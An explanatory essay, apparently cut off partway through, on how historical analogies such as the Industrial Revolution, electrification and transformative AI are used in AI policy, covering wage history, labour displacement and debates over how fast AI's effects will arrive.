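# Historical and artistic analogies in AI policy: what they claim, how they persuade and where they fail

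## What is a historical analogy, and why do policymakers use one for AI?

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the potential of artificial intelligence (AI) as "An industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." The phrase contains three historical analogies. A historical analogy explains something new by comparing it with something in the past, on the assumption that some of what was true then will be true again. Officials, company leaders and researchers often compare AI with the steam engine, electricity, the printing press or the atomic bomb. These analogies make different claims about AI and make different policies seem natural.

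The plan's introduction explains its three comparisons. The industrial revolution means new materials, chemicals, drugs and ways of harnessing energy. The information revolution means new forms of education, media and communication. The renaissance means intellectual work, including reading ancient scrolls that scholars had thought unreadable, making breakthroughs in scientific and mathematical theory, and creating new kinds of art.

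AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's recommendations as plain text. The drafters did not sort them under these comparisons, but many fit under one. If AI is an industrial revolution, government should clear the way for building, and the plan would speed up permits for data centres and chip factories and expand the electric grid. It would also fund robotics and retraining for workers whom AI displaces. If AI is an information revolution, the content of AI output becomes a public matter, and the government would buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". If AI is a renaissance, the state becomes a patron, paying for automated laboratories and opening up scientific datasets. The fit is loose in places. None of the plan's thirty headings concerns art, and "renaissance" appears again under manufacturing, where the drafters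 called for "a new industrial renaissance".

Three officials signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. On the day of the plan's release, Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser in Kratsios's office, credited it to them in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. But Ball did much of the writing. "For the vast majority of that process, I personally held the pen," he said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving government. He asked each agency to clear only the recommendations relevant to it, so the comparisons in the introduction probably received little agency review, though other White House offices saw the whole text about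 a month before the release.

Ball also hinted at why officials use comparisons. He told Statecraft that many people in government have no ready-made abstractions for thinking about AI, and that a White House chief of staff looks about ten days ahead, so advice has to be useful at once. A comparison with something everybody learned about in school quickly gives officials a way to think about AI.

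Lawyers also use analogies because courts often decide new cases by likening them to old ones. *AI is Like…*, a review of the subject from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that extending an existing law by analogy can also take less effort than writing a new one. But more than one analogy is usually available. Plaintiffs suing the makers of image generators supported their claim of copyright infringement by calling the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Others answered that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, a comparison that weakens the infringement claim.

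### What carries over

Every such comparison has a source, the familiar case, and a target, the case the speaker wants to explain. In an analogy, the speaker argues that relations in the source also hold in the target. In a metaphor, the speaker talks about one thing as if it were another, often without saying which similarities matter.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner published an influential account of analogy, called structure mapping, in 1983. She argued that people carry over relations between objects and leave out properties of single objects, which she called attributes. When a schoolbook compares an atom with the solar system, nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow and hot like the sun. Readers infer that the nucleus is more massive than its electrons and attracts them, and that the electrons revolve around it, as the planets revolve around the sun. They ignore some relations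 too, such as the sun being hotter than the planets, which plays no part in explaining the orbits. People prefer relations that are connected by cause and effect, a preference Gentner called systematicity.

An AI example shows the procedure at work. In a steam-powered factory, belts and shafts carried power from the engine to the machines, so owners had to group the work close to the engine. Small electric motors removed that constraint. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, report that electric motors went from under 5% of installed horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 to over 80% by 1930, and that their contribution to productivity went far beyond cheaper power, because owners could now put each machine wherever it worked best. Someone who compares AI with the electric motor is proposing a mapping like this one:

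| Electric motor in a factory (source) | Language model in an office (target) |
|---|---|
| The motor supplies one general function, rotary motion, to many kinds of machine. | The model supplies one general function, producing and transforming text, to many kinds of work. |
| Motors get cheaper and better, so more factories adopt them. | Models get cheaper and better, so more firms adopt them. |
| Belts and shafts had dictated where each machine stood. | The scarce time of specialists has dictated who handles a document, and in what order. |
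| Cheaper power saves money directly. | Cheaper drafting saves money directly. |
| Redesigning the factory around the motor brings gains well beyond that saving. | Redesigning the office around the model will bring gains well beyond that saving. |

The table leaves out copper, magnets and noise because they are attributes. The bottom row is the reason for making the comparison. A manager can check the other rows by looking around the office, but the bottom right-hand cell is inferred from the source and could be false even if everything above it is true.

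A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens a particular conclusion. A motor spins and a language model does not, but this is not a disanalogy here because nothing in the table depends on spinning. A more important difference is that an AI agent can help plan and carry out the reorganisation of an office, whereas a motor could not plan a new factory layout. This weakens the conclusion, which some people draw from electrification, that the larger gains must take decades to arrive, but not the conclusion that the gains come from redesign. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that AI also differs from the agricultural and industrial revolutions in how it spreads. Those revolutions began in particular sectors and regions, while AI is spreading through almost every industry at once over existing digital networks. If so, the past is a poor guide to which workers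 will be affected first.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that people think in metaphors as well as speak in them, often without doing so deliberately. In their example, English speakers talk of attacking positions, defending claims and shooting down arguments because they understand argument in terms of war. This highlights the contest in an argument and hides the cooperation, such as the time the two people give each other.

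American AI policy uses the metaphor of a race. The Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it cites the space race as precedent. The metaphor implies rivals, a winner and a finish line, and readers accept all three without being given an argument for them. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, called the contest "very like the Space Race" but said that this race has no finish line.

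Brookie, Herr and colleagues wrote a response to the plan for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In it, Trey Herr asked what the country was racing toward and said that without an answer it will be hard to say when it has won. Although he questioned this comparison, Herr then made another, to the British-German naval race at the turn of the twentieth century, in which new ideas kept costing more than expected and stopping meant handing the lead to the other side.

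The Institute for Law & AI catalogues 55 framings of AI, including brain, alien and forklift. It treats "metaphor" and "analogy" as roughly interchangeable, partly because people seem to process them in similar ways. It also says that in some sense neither can be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems fair for a loose metaphor like the forklift, but it doesn't hold for an analogy someone has used to make a forecast, because the forecast can be wrong.

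### Five uses of a comparison

People use comparisons to describe, explain, predict, prescribe and persuade, and a comparison that serves one of these purposes well can fail at another. For example, comparing AI to the electric motor helps describe a technology used in every industry and explain why buying it is only the first step. The comparison is much less reliable for predicting how long the remaining steps will take, and it doesn't help decide who should receive the gains.

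A forecast based on analogy depends heavily on which historical case the forecaster picks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI is a light bulb, a dynamo (an electric generator) or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it spread. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to the earlier rate. The dynamo stands for technologies that set off further inventions across the economy, and the microscope for inventions that improve the process of invention. Both kinds affect productivity growth for longer than the light bulb did.

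Suppose a new tool raises output per hour by 5% and takes ten years to spread. If it is like the light bulb, it adds about half a percentage point to productivity growth each year for a decade and then adds nothing. If it is like the dynamo or the microscope, it still adds to growth in year eleven. Governments have to decide during the first decade, when a statistician might not be able to tell from the productivity figures alone which kind of tool it is. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a follow-up article by Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), still describes the effect on labour productivity as uncertain.

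Using an analogy to recommend a policy requires more assumptions than using it to make a prediction. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, warned governments against letting AI go the way of nuclear power, "a foundation for a future of abundance, abandoned and left unrealized". He wanted them to focus less on speculative risks and more on opportunities. The comparison supports that advice only if excessive fear was what held nuclear power back and caution about AI works in the same way. Even then, the advice depends on judging that the lost benefits outweigh the harms that caution prevents. That judgement is partly about values, so facts about nuclear power can't settle it.

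A comparison can persuade people whether or not it is accurate. The Action Plan presented its three transformations as a potential. Two weeks later, at the APEC meeting in Korea, Kratsios told ministers that AI "already heralds" all of them, in a speech inviting their countries to buy packages of American AI. Experiments can test whether such language persuades anyone, and researchers have studied its effects on the public and on officials.

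The choice of historical sources can help persuade readers before they apply any relation from those sources to AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) also makes three comparisons, to nuclear technology for risk, to the Industrial Revolution for transformation, and to computing for continuity. The White House list has no counterpart to nuclear technology. Its three sources are all episodes that most people now remember as progress, and a reader who starts from them will find haste more natural than caution.

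### Two terms with history built in

Some of the vocabulary of AI policy already contains a historical comparison. "General-purpose technology" is a mild example. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg define it as a technology that many sectors use, that has the potential to keep improving, and that makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. They had the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor in mind. The category has since grown, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.

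The definition lists traits, so economists can check whether AI has them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI has all three. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) conclude more cautiously that, on early evidence, generative AI appears to have the traits, but that the productivity gains may not come immediately and their full size will depend on policy.

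The theory of general-purpose technologies, which underlies the comparison of AI with steam and electricity, implies that markets left alone underinvest in innovation. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the maker of the technology and the firms that apply it each benefit from the other's inventions, and neither can collect the full value of its own. The sectors that share the technology also benefit from one another, because demand from one encourages improvements that all of them can use. If these parties deal with each other only through arm's-length market transactions, they innovate "too little, too late". The comparison often accompanies calls for government to get out of the way, but deregulation does not follow from the theory. Nor does the theory show that any particular government programme would do better than the market.

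"Transformative AI" goes further, because here the comparison is the definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term to explain the priorities of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He defined it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves a lot of room for judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these descriptions:

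- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The description about jobs and wages can be understood without the historical comparison, but the other two require the reader to think back to the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

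Karnofsky also argued from those revolutions that it would be a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented or impossible, since two have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. This is a sound argument for keeping the possibility open, but two cases can hardly support more than that, and Karnofsky did not claim that they did. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, based chiefly on conversations with AI researchers about recent progress and the remaining technical problems.

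People may mean different things by "transformative AI". Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most newcomers misread the definition, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the changes that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise notes that many of the effects people call transformative fall far short of that standard. The term has nonetheless entered ordinary policy talk. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that when Ball announced the move in June 2026, he explained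 it by pointing to the company's breakthroughs "on the path to transformative AI".

Anyone who asks when transformative AI will arrive is therefore already using the Industrial Revolution as a measure. This can be harmless, since Karnofsky's definition concerns the size of a change and leaves open how it comes about. Engineers likewise rate engines in horsepower without assuming that engines work like horses. But it is easy to assume that AI will also follow the Industrial Revolution in its pace, its creation of new jobs and its eventual rise in wages. Economic historians still dispute how the workers who lived through the Industrial Revolution fared.

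## What does the Industrial Revolution show about work, wages and policy?

US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that the world faced "the extraordinary prospect of a new industrial revolution". Euronews (2025) reported that he put it on a par with the invention of the steam engine. He used the analogy to argue against too much regulation, saying that the revolution "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks (quoted in VOA, *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*). In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) also said that AI would never replace human beings, that he expected workers to earn higher wages, and that they would have a seat at the table in major policy decisions.

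Pope Leo XIV (2025) took a different lesson from the Industrial Revolution. Two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly in honour of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* addressed "the social question" during the first industrial revolution. He said that "another industrial revolution" and AI now posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he also held that a wage must be enough to live on even if the worker had agreed to less, and that the state should protect workers. Leo XIV signed his own encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), that was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the letter concerns "safeguarding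 the human person".

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has used economic history both to reassure and to warn. *AI will not be a mass destroyer of jobs* (Hogg, 2024) quoted him as saying, "I'm an economic historian. Economies adapt". By December 2025 he was stressing displacement. He told the BBC that the Industrial Revolution "didn't cause mass unemployment, but it did displace people from jobs", and guessed that AI would do much the same (City AM, *Bailey sounds alarm on AI as youth unemployment jumps*). In *Can AI make Cutlery?*, a May 2026 speech to the cutlers of Sheffield, he said "History isn't a great help here" when discussing what a technology like AI does to employment.

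Bailey's statements are compatible, since an economy can adapt while many of the people in it do not. Vance's argument is much stronger if workers shared in the gains fairly soon. But Leo XIV's comparison would hold under almost any revision of the wage statistics, because Leo XIII was writing about what employers owe to workers, at a time when British wages had been rising for about fifty years.

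### How Robert Allen measured the pause

According to Econlib, an online economics library, economic historians now argue mainly about when industrialisation made British workers better off, rather than whether it did. Pessimists see no marked improvement before the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, if not earlier.

The pessimists' best-known figures come from *Engels' pause*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009). Allen reported that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (the wage adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. He called the first period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s and accused industrialists of growing rich on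 it.

Allen had to assemble these numbers from several older series. For wages, he relied on Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), which estimates manual workers' earnings and cost of living from 1770 to 1870. For output per worker, he divided national output by the number of people with an occupation. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley had estimated output for only five years in the period (1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860). Allen interpolated the other years, including 1840, the end point of his comparison.

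Allen also estimated that labour's share of income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%. He calculated profits as what remained of national output after wages and land rents, so an error in any of those three figures also affects his profit estimate.

To explain the pause, Allen used a growth model in which output Y depends on labour L, capital K and land T:

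Y = f(AL, K, T)

A stands for technical progress, which makes each worker count as more than one. When A rises quickly, the effect is the same as adding many workers without adding tools or buildings. Capital becomes scarce and earns a higher return. Because capital and labour are poor substitutes in the model, the owners of capital also get a larger share of total income. They save and invest part of what they receive. Eventually the stock of capital catches up, and wages then rise in line with output. Allen chose the model's parameters to match the income shares of 1770 and 1860. He did not impose the timing in between, but the model's turning point still falls in about the right place.

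He then simulated the period again, changing one thing at a time. When productivity growth stayed at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not rise. With technical progress but no population growth, the pause in wages disappeared, because there was no fast-growing workforce to equip.

Allen wrote that letting wages rise in line with productivity was "not a viable option", because profits had to pay for the investment. Critics of the technology industry like to cite his figures, but his account also contains an argument against redistributing profits. That argument doesn't transfer easily to AI, because a company that wants to build data centres today can raise money from savers all over the world and need not wait for profits at home to grow.

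### Prices, population and war

The size of the pause depends heavily on prices, which changed so sharply in these years that the choice of starting year can make a history much gloomier or more cheerful. UMass Dartmouth's *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016) reports the price index from Lindert and Williamson's *English Workers’ Living Standards During the Industrial Revolution* (1983). Prices rose by 72.5% between 1788–92 and 1809–15, fell by 27.3% by 1820–26, and fell by another 26% by 1846–50. A worker whose money wage never changed could therefore buy about 8% more in the late 1840s than around 1790, but about 86% more than at the wartime peak in prices.

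Much of the rise in prices came from the Napoleonic Wars and bad harvests, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept food expensive until 1846. Some historians blame these events, rather than machines, for the slow growth of wages. Allen acknowledged that they deserved attention but thought them incidental, because his model reproduces the pause without them. However, he calibrated the model to years in which the wars and the Corn Laws were already affecting incomes, which weakens his argument. If these events did cause much of the pause, the pause is less relevant to AI.

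Estimates of the wages also differ. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, brought several together and corrected Allen's figure for output to 39%, which is what Allen's own method should have given.

| Change in Britain between 1780 and 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein (Allen's headline figure) | +12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | +18% |
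| Real earnings, Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% |
| Real earnings, Clark | +46.5% |
| Output per worker, as Allen gave it | +46% |
| Output per worker, as Crafts corrected it | +39% |
| Output per worker, from a newer dataset | +38% |

Gregory Clark's figures would mean that workers' pay grew faster than output. Allen answered that Clark had improved some parts of the price index and made others worse, and that even Clark's series shows wages stagnating for a while. Most estimates of yearly income start from a day's wage and guess how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead used the pay of workers hired by the year, and concluded that the usual method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

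But higher yearly income may partly reflect more work. Evidence suggests that working hours rose considerably, and Allen says he did not adjust for a longer working year. Feinstein adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants each worker supported and the drawbacks of living in crowded towns, which wage figures don't capture. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic wage series.

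Crafts kept Allen's earnings figures and changed what he divided them by. To find out how well workers lived, an economist divides their wages by the prices of what they bought. To find out how income was split between workers and owners, the economist has to divide by the prices of what the country produced. With w for the money wage, p for the price of output, and Y/L for output per worker, the formula is:

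labour's share = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

In Britain the two sets of prices diverged, because workers spent much of their pay on food while manufacturers sold cotton cloth that was rapidly getting cheaper. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports relative to imports fell by almost half. So the wage bill kept pace with what firms earned even though workers could buy little more with their pay. Some of the gain presumably went to foreigners who bought the cloth. Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4%. In Crafts's figures profits also took a growing share, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but this came out of landlords' share.

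Something similar could happen with AI. If it makes legal drafting and software very cheap but doesn't lower rents, workers could keep the same share of national income and still feel hardly any richer, because they spend little on software and a lot on rent.

Crafts also thought that slow wage growth was a respectable result given Britain's rapid population growth. The population grew by about 0.36% a year from 1700 to 1770 and by 1.13% a year over the next half-century. The pre-industrial economy could absorb just under 0.5% a year before wages fell. He estimated that the extra people would once have cut real wages by about 25%, but wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts (2021) repeats in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* that this may have been a good outcome. Rich countries in 2026 have no such population boom, so this cause of slow wage growth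 is missing from the AI case.

Defenders of the technology industry have used these revisions. In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, a reply to the columnist James Pethokoukis. Pethokoukis, an enthusiast for technology, had accepted the pause and worried that politicians today would slow AI down rather than wait for the gains to reach workers. ITIF answered that the pause is at best contested. It pointed to a stable labour share, the debts of the Napoleonic Wars and repeated poor harvests. It also pointed to productivity growth that averaged below 0.4% a year until 1830, which in its view left little new output for workers or owners to capture.

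The argument from low productivity is a good one. It comes from Crafts's research, published in final form as *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022), which found that output per worker rose by only 16% over the fifty years from 1770. But wages did lag. On Crafts's figures, output per worker rose 1.6 times as much as wages between 1770 and 1840, and ITIF itself reported a lag when it summarised the same research five years earlier (ITIF, 2020). War debts and bad harvests help explain the lag, but they can't show that there wasn't one. ITIF also quotes Lindert and Williamson on large gains after 1820, which is fair, but they published fifteen years before Feinstein's estimates, and 1820 is about half a century into the Industrial Revolution. Allen coined the phrase "Engels' pause" in a 2009 article that concludes that Marx's forecast of ever-deeper misery was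 wrong, so ITIF is mistaken to distrust the phrase because "Engels said this".

Average wages, then, probably rose slowly for two generations and fell behind output, though by less than Allen's headline claim suggests. Crafts warned that economists who want an example of rapid labour-saving progress badly hurting labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". ITIF can use that against the pessimists, but if technical progress was slow, the Industrial Revolution also offers little reassurance about the effects of rapid progress.

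### The hand-loom weavers and the Luddites

Average wages can rise slowly even as wages in a whole trade collapse. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson report that the real wages of hand-loom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. They write that historians dispute the economy-wide average, but that the collapse in weavers' wages is "incontrovertible".

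Machines helped the weavers at first. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, and merchants needed far more weavers to turn it into cloth. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so many people took it up, and pay fell as their numbers grew and the wars disrupted exports. Power looms contributed little to this early fall in pay. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, compared with some 200,000 hand-loom weavers in cotton. By 1833 it had about 100,000 power looms, and over the next thirty years the hand trade in cotton almost disappeared. Someone who took up weaving at twenty in 1806 could easily have spent the rest of their working life in a declining trade.

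Sheffield had a milder version of the same sequence. According to Bailey, early innovation there enlarged the old craft trades because the inventions that would replace them came later. Steady employment in a job during the first years of a new technology is therefore little reassurance that the job will last. The number of weavers also grew for decades after spinning moved into factories.

The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he accepted that replacing workers with machines could seriously harm them.

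The Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They included weavers in Lancashire and cloth finishers in Yorkshire, but the movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire. These knitters earned their living on knitting frames, an Elizabethan invention that *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England’s Bailey Warns* (Insurance Journal, 2025) lists among Bailey's historical examples. They were angry that some employers used wide frames and untrained workers to make shoddy stockings and drive down pay, but they did not object to the frames as such.

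The state sided with the employers. In 1808 the Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers, and in 1809 Parliament repealed old laws that restricted machinery and untrained labour in the woollen industry. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. The authorities at York hanged seventeen men in January 1813.

These events are the best historical support for Vance's position. According to tradition, Elizabeth I refused the inventor of the knitting frame a patent because she feared for the livelihoods of hand knitters. Two centuries later Parliament refused to protect such trades, and Britain industrialised first, though most of the people who were harmed could not vote. It is unclear whether a minimum wage for weavers would have made industrialisation much slower, since nobody tested this.

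### How late the laws came

Parliament did eventually regulate factory work, pay for schools and widen the vote, but slowly.

| Policy | Early step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Factory work | 1833: Parliament bars children under nine from most textile mills and creates inspectors. | 1847: It limits women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. |
| Poor relief | 1795: Magistrates at Speenhamland top up low wages from local taxes, and other parishes copy them. | 1834: Parliament restricts relief and pushes the able-bodied poor towards workhouses. |
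| Schooling | 1833: The state makes its first grant for school buildings. | 1870 and 1880: It fills gaps in school provision, then makes attendance compulsory for young children. |
| The vote | 1832: Parliament enfranchises many middle-class men. | 1867 and 1918: It adds many urban working men, then almost all men and most women over thirty. |

Poor relief was the exception to the general direction. It became harsher in 1834, when hand-loom weavers were desperate, so a displaced weaver of the 1830s got less help from the state than one in 1800 might have had.

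Votes for working men and compulsory schooling can't have ended the pause in wage growth, though a popular story credits them with it. Real wages were growing again by the 1830s or 1840s, well before working men had the vote or their children had to attend school. Allen attributes the renewed growth to capital accumulation. The later reforms may well have helped to keep wages rising after 1870, and the factory acts protected children whatever they did to average pay.

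The factory acts also bear on Vance's warning. Output per worker grew faster between 1830 and 1860, when Parliament was regulating mills, than in the thirty years before, so regulation as such did not kill the Industrial Revolution. Vance might fairly reply that he was talking about overregulation, and that British law limited who worked in the mills and for how long, but not what inventors could build. A rule that delays the release of an AI model is a different kind of restriction, so Victorian factory law is weak evidence about its effects either way.

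The politics differ too, because workers displaced by AI can vote and, in most rich countries, can already claim some form of unemployment benefit. A government that tried to wait out a forty-year pause would probably lose office long before it ended. Pethokoukis had roughly this worry, and it gives people who want AI to advance quickly their own reason to care how soon workers benefit.

### Will new work appear again?

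People who expect AI to be good for workers usually point out that machines have been taking over tasks for more than two centuries, and most people still have jobs because new kinds of work appeared. Bailey borrowed a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that explains how this can happen and how it can fail.

A new technology displaces people from tasks that it does more cheaply, as when a chatbot replaces a customer service agent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. They contrast it with a reinstatement effect, the creation of new tasks for people, such as the work of data scientists. There is also a productivity effect, in which lower costs lead firms to sell more, so they need more people for the work machines can't do. Bailey gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to read scans faster, so that more patients get treatment and hospitals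 need more doctors. He also allows for a case in which AI mostly replaces labour. Profits then gain at the expense of wages and total employment may fall, though workers with certain skills earn more.

Demand may have to grow a lot for the productivity effect to increase the amount of work. Suppose AI cuts the time a doctor spends on each scan from ten minutes to five. If hospitals order 50% more scans, they need a quarter fewer doctor-hours. The work for doctors grows only if the number of scans more than doubles. That may happen where long waiting lists have held back demand. It is less likely for payroll, since a company needs its payroll done only once each pay period.

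New tasks make up for lost work only if three conditions hold. People must be able to do the tasks better or more cheaply than machines can, displaced workers must be able to learn them and often to move to where they are, and the tasks must arrive in time. In the nineteenth century the first condition held almost automatically, because a power loom could only weave and so could not do the new railway jobs of clerks and signalmen. The other two conditions often failed, which is why a generation of weavers could be ruined even as employment grew.

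Those who doubt the comparison reply that AI threatens the first condition itself. The same model that drafts contracts can often take up a newly invented office task without being redesigned. If a new task would pay a person £20 an hour, and AI can do it equally well for £2, the task will not support the old wage. Economists sometimes answer with comparative advantage: even if AI is better at everything, it makes sense to use limited AI capacity where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. That's correct as long as AI capacity stays scarce. But comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have useful work to do, not that the work will pay enough to live on.

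Some work may still remain for people, because customers may want a human nurse or teacher, the law may require a human to take responsibility, and physical work presents its own obstacles to automation, at least until robots improve. Nineteenth-century evidence can't show how many people such jobs could employ, or at what wages, because no machine then competed for new work across so many occupations.

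Later technologies don't settle the question either, and the steam age alone would have been a poor guide to their effects. In Bailey's account, electrified mass production raised demand for skilled workers and their wages fairly quickly, and income inequality fell. The spread of computers and the internet coincided with low unemployment, but labour's share of income held roughly constant in Britain and declined in the United States.

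In 2026, AI's effect on jobs is still unclear. Bailey said in May that AI might still be in an experimental phase, when productivity can slow down. He also said it may affect more skilled jobs than earlier technologies did, along with entry-level ones. Youth unemployment in Britain had already jumped when he gave his BBC interview in December 2025, and City AM reported the jump alongside the interview. But youth unemployment rises in most weak job markets, so the jump alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

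If AI turns out to be squeezing out beginners, its effect would differ from that of the early factories. Mill owners replaced skilled adults with unskilled workers, many of them children, so experienced craftsmen suffered, and the new jobs, however miserable, were easy to enter. A firm that lets AI do its trainees' work keeps its senior staff but closes the route by which people become senior. This is what Bailey meant when he said, as Insurance Journal reported, that AI could hit the pipeline of talent.

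In Sheffield, Bailey mainly recommended investing in education and AI skills, which he said would "unambiguously" help. Such investment would help workers as long as trained people can do some tasks more cheaply than AI. But training takes years, and the tasks may change before a course ends.

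## Would transformative AI be faster or larger than the Industrial Revolution?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Guardian in August 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and maybe ten times faster. If he is right, changes that took British workers two generations could take a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), however, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and think its economic effects will take decades to arrive.

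*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counts even "transformative, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet" as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. Their argument depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In a slide presentation of the same title, Narayanan gives the large language model as an example of an invention and the AI code editor as an innovation, meaning a product built on it. Diffusion comes last, as people adopt the product and then change how they work. A company can release a better model every few months, but a hospital may need years to decide whether to trust one with prescriptions. In safety-critical fields, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

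In the subtitle of a May 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor denied that any capability threshold "will lead to sudden impacts". But in November 2025 they published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid change. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal, so they disagree mainly about whether such a system is close. A critic complained in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

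The case for explosive change comes from economic models in which AI does research. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that in some of these models, many years of progress happen in months. Human researchers are scarce, and it takes over twenty years to raise and educate one. If AI can do research, a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, and the copies can work on making better AI researchers.

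Whether this loop explodes depends on how much each doubling of AI's ability speeds up research, and how much more research the next doubling takes. Suppose each doubling triples the research a company gets done in a month, while the next doubling takes twice as much research because the easy ideas have already been found. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes eight and the third a little over five. The times add up to thirty-six months, so mathematically ability becomes infinite after three years. In practice chips, electricity or something else would run out first. If each doubling instead only doubles monthly research, while the next takes three times as much, the doublings take twelve, eighteen and twenty-seven months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI is doing the research.

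Nobody knows the real value of either number well. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. But they studied human researchers, so their estimate bears on only one of the two numbers.

### Forty years to electrify a factory

The best-known historical evidence for slow change comes from the economist Paul David's 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". Economists at the time were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though computers seemed to be everywhere. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) repeats David's figure that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb.

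Factories had hardly begun to change either. Steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power for their machinery, according to Devine (1983). Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and largely replaced it by 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

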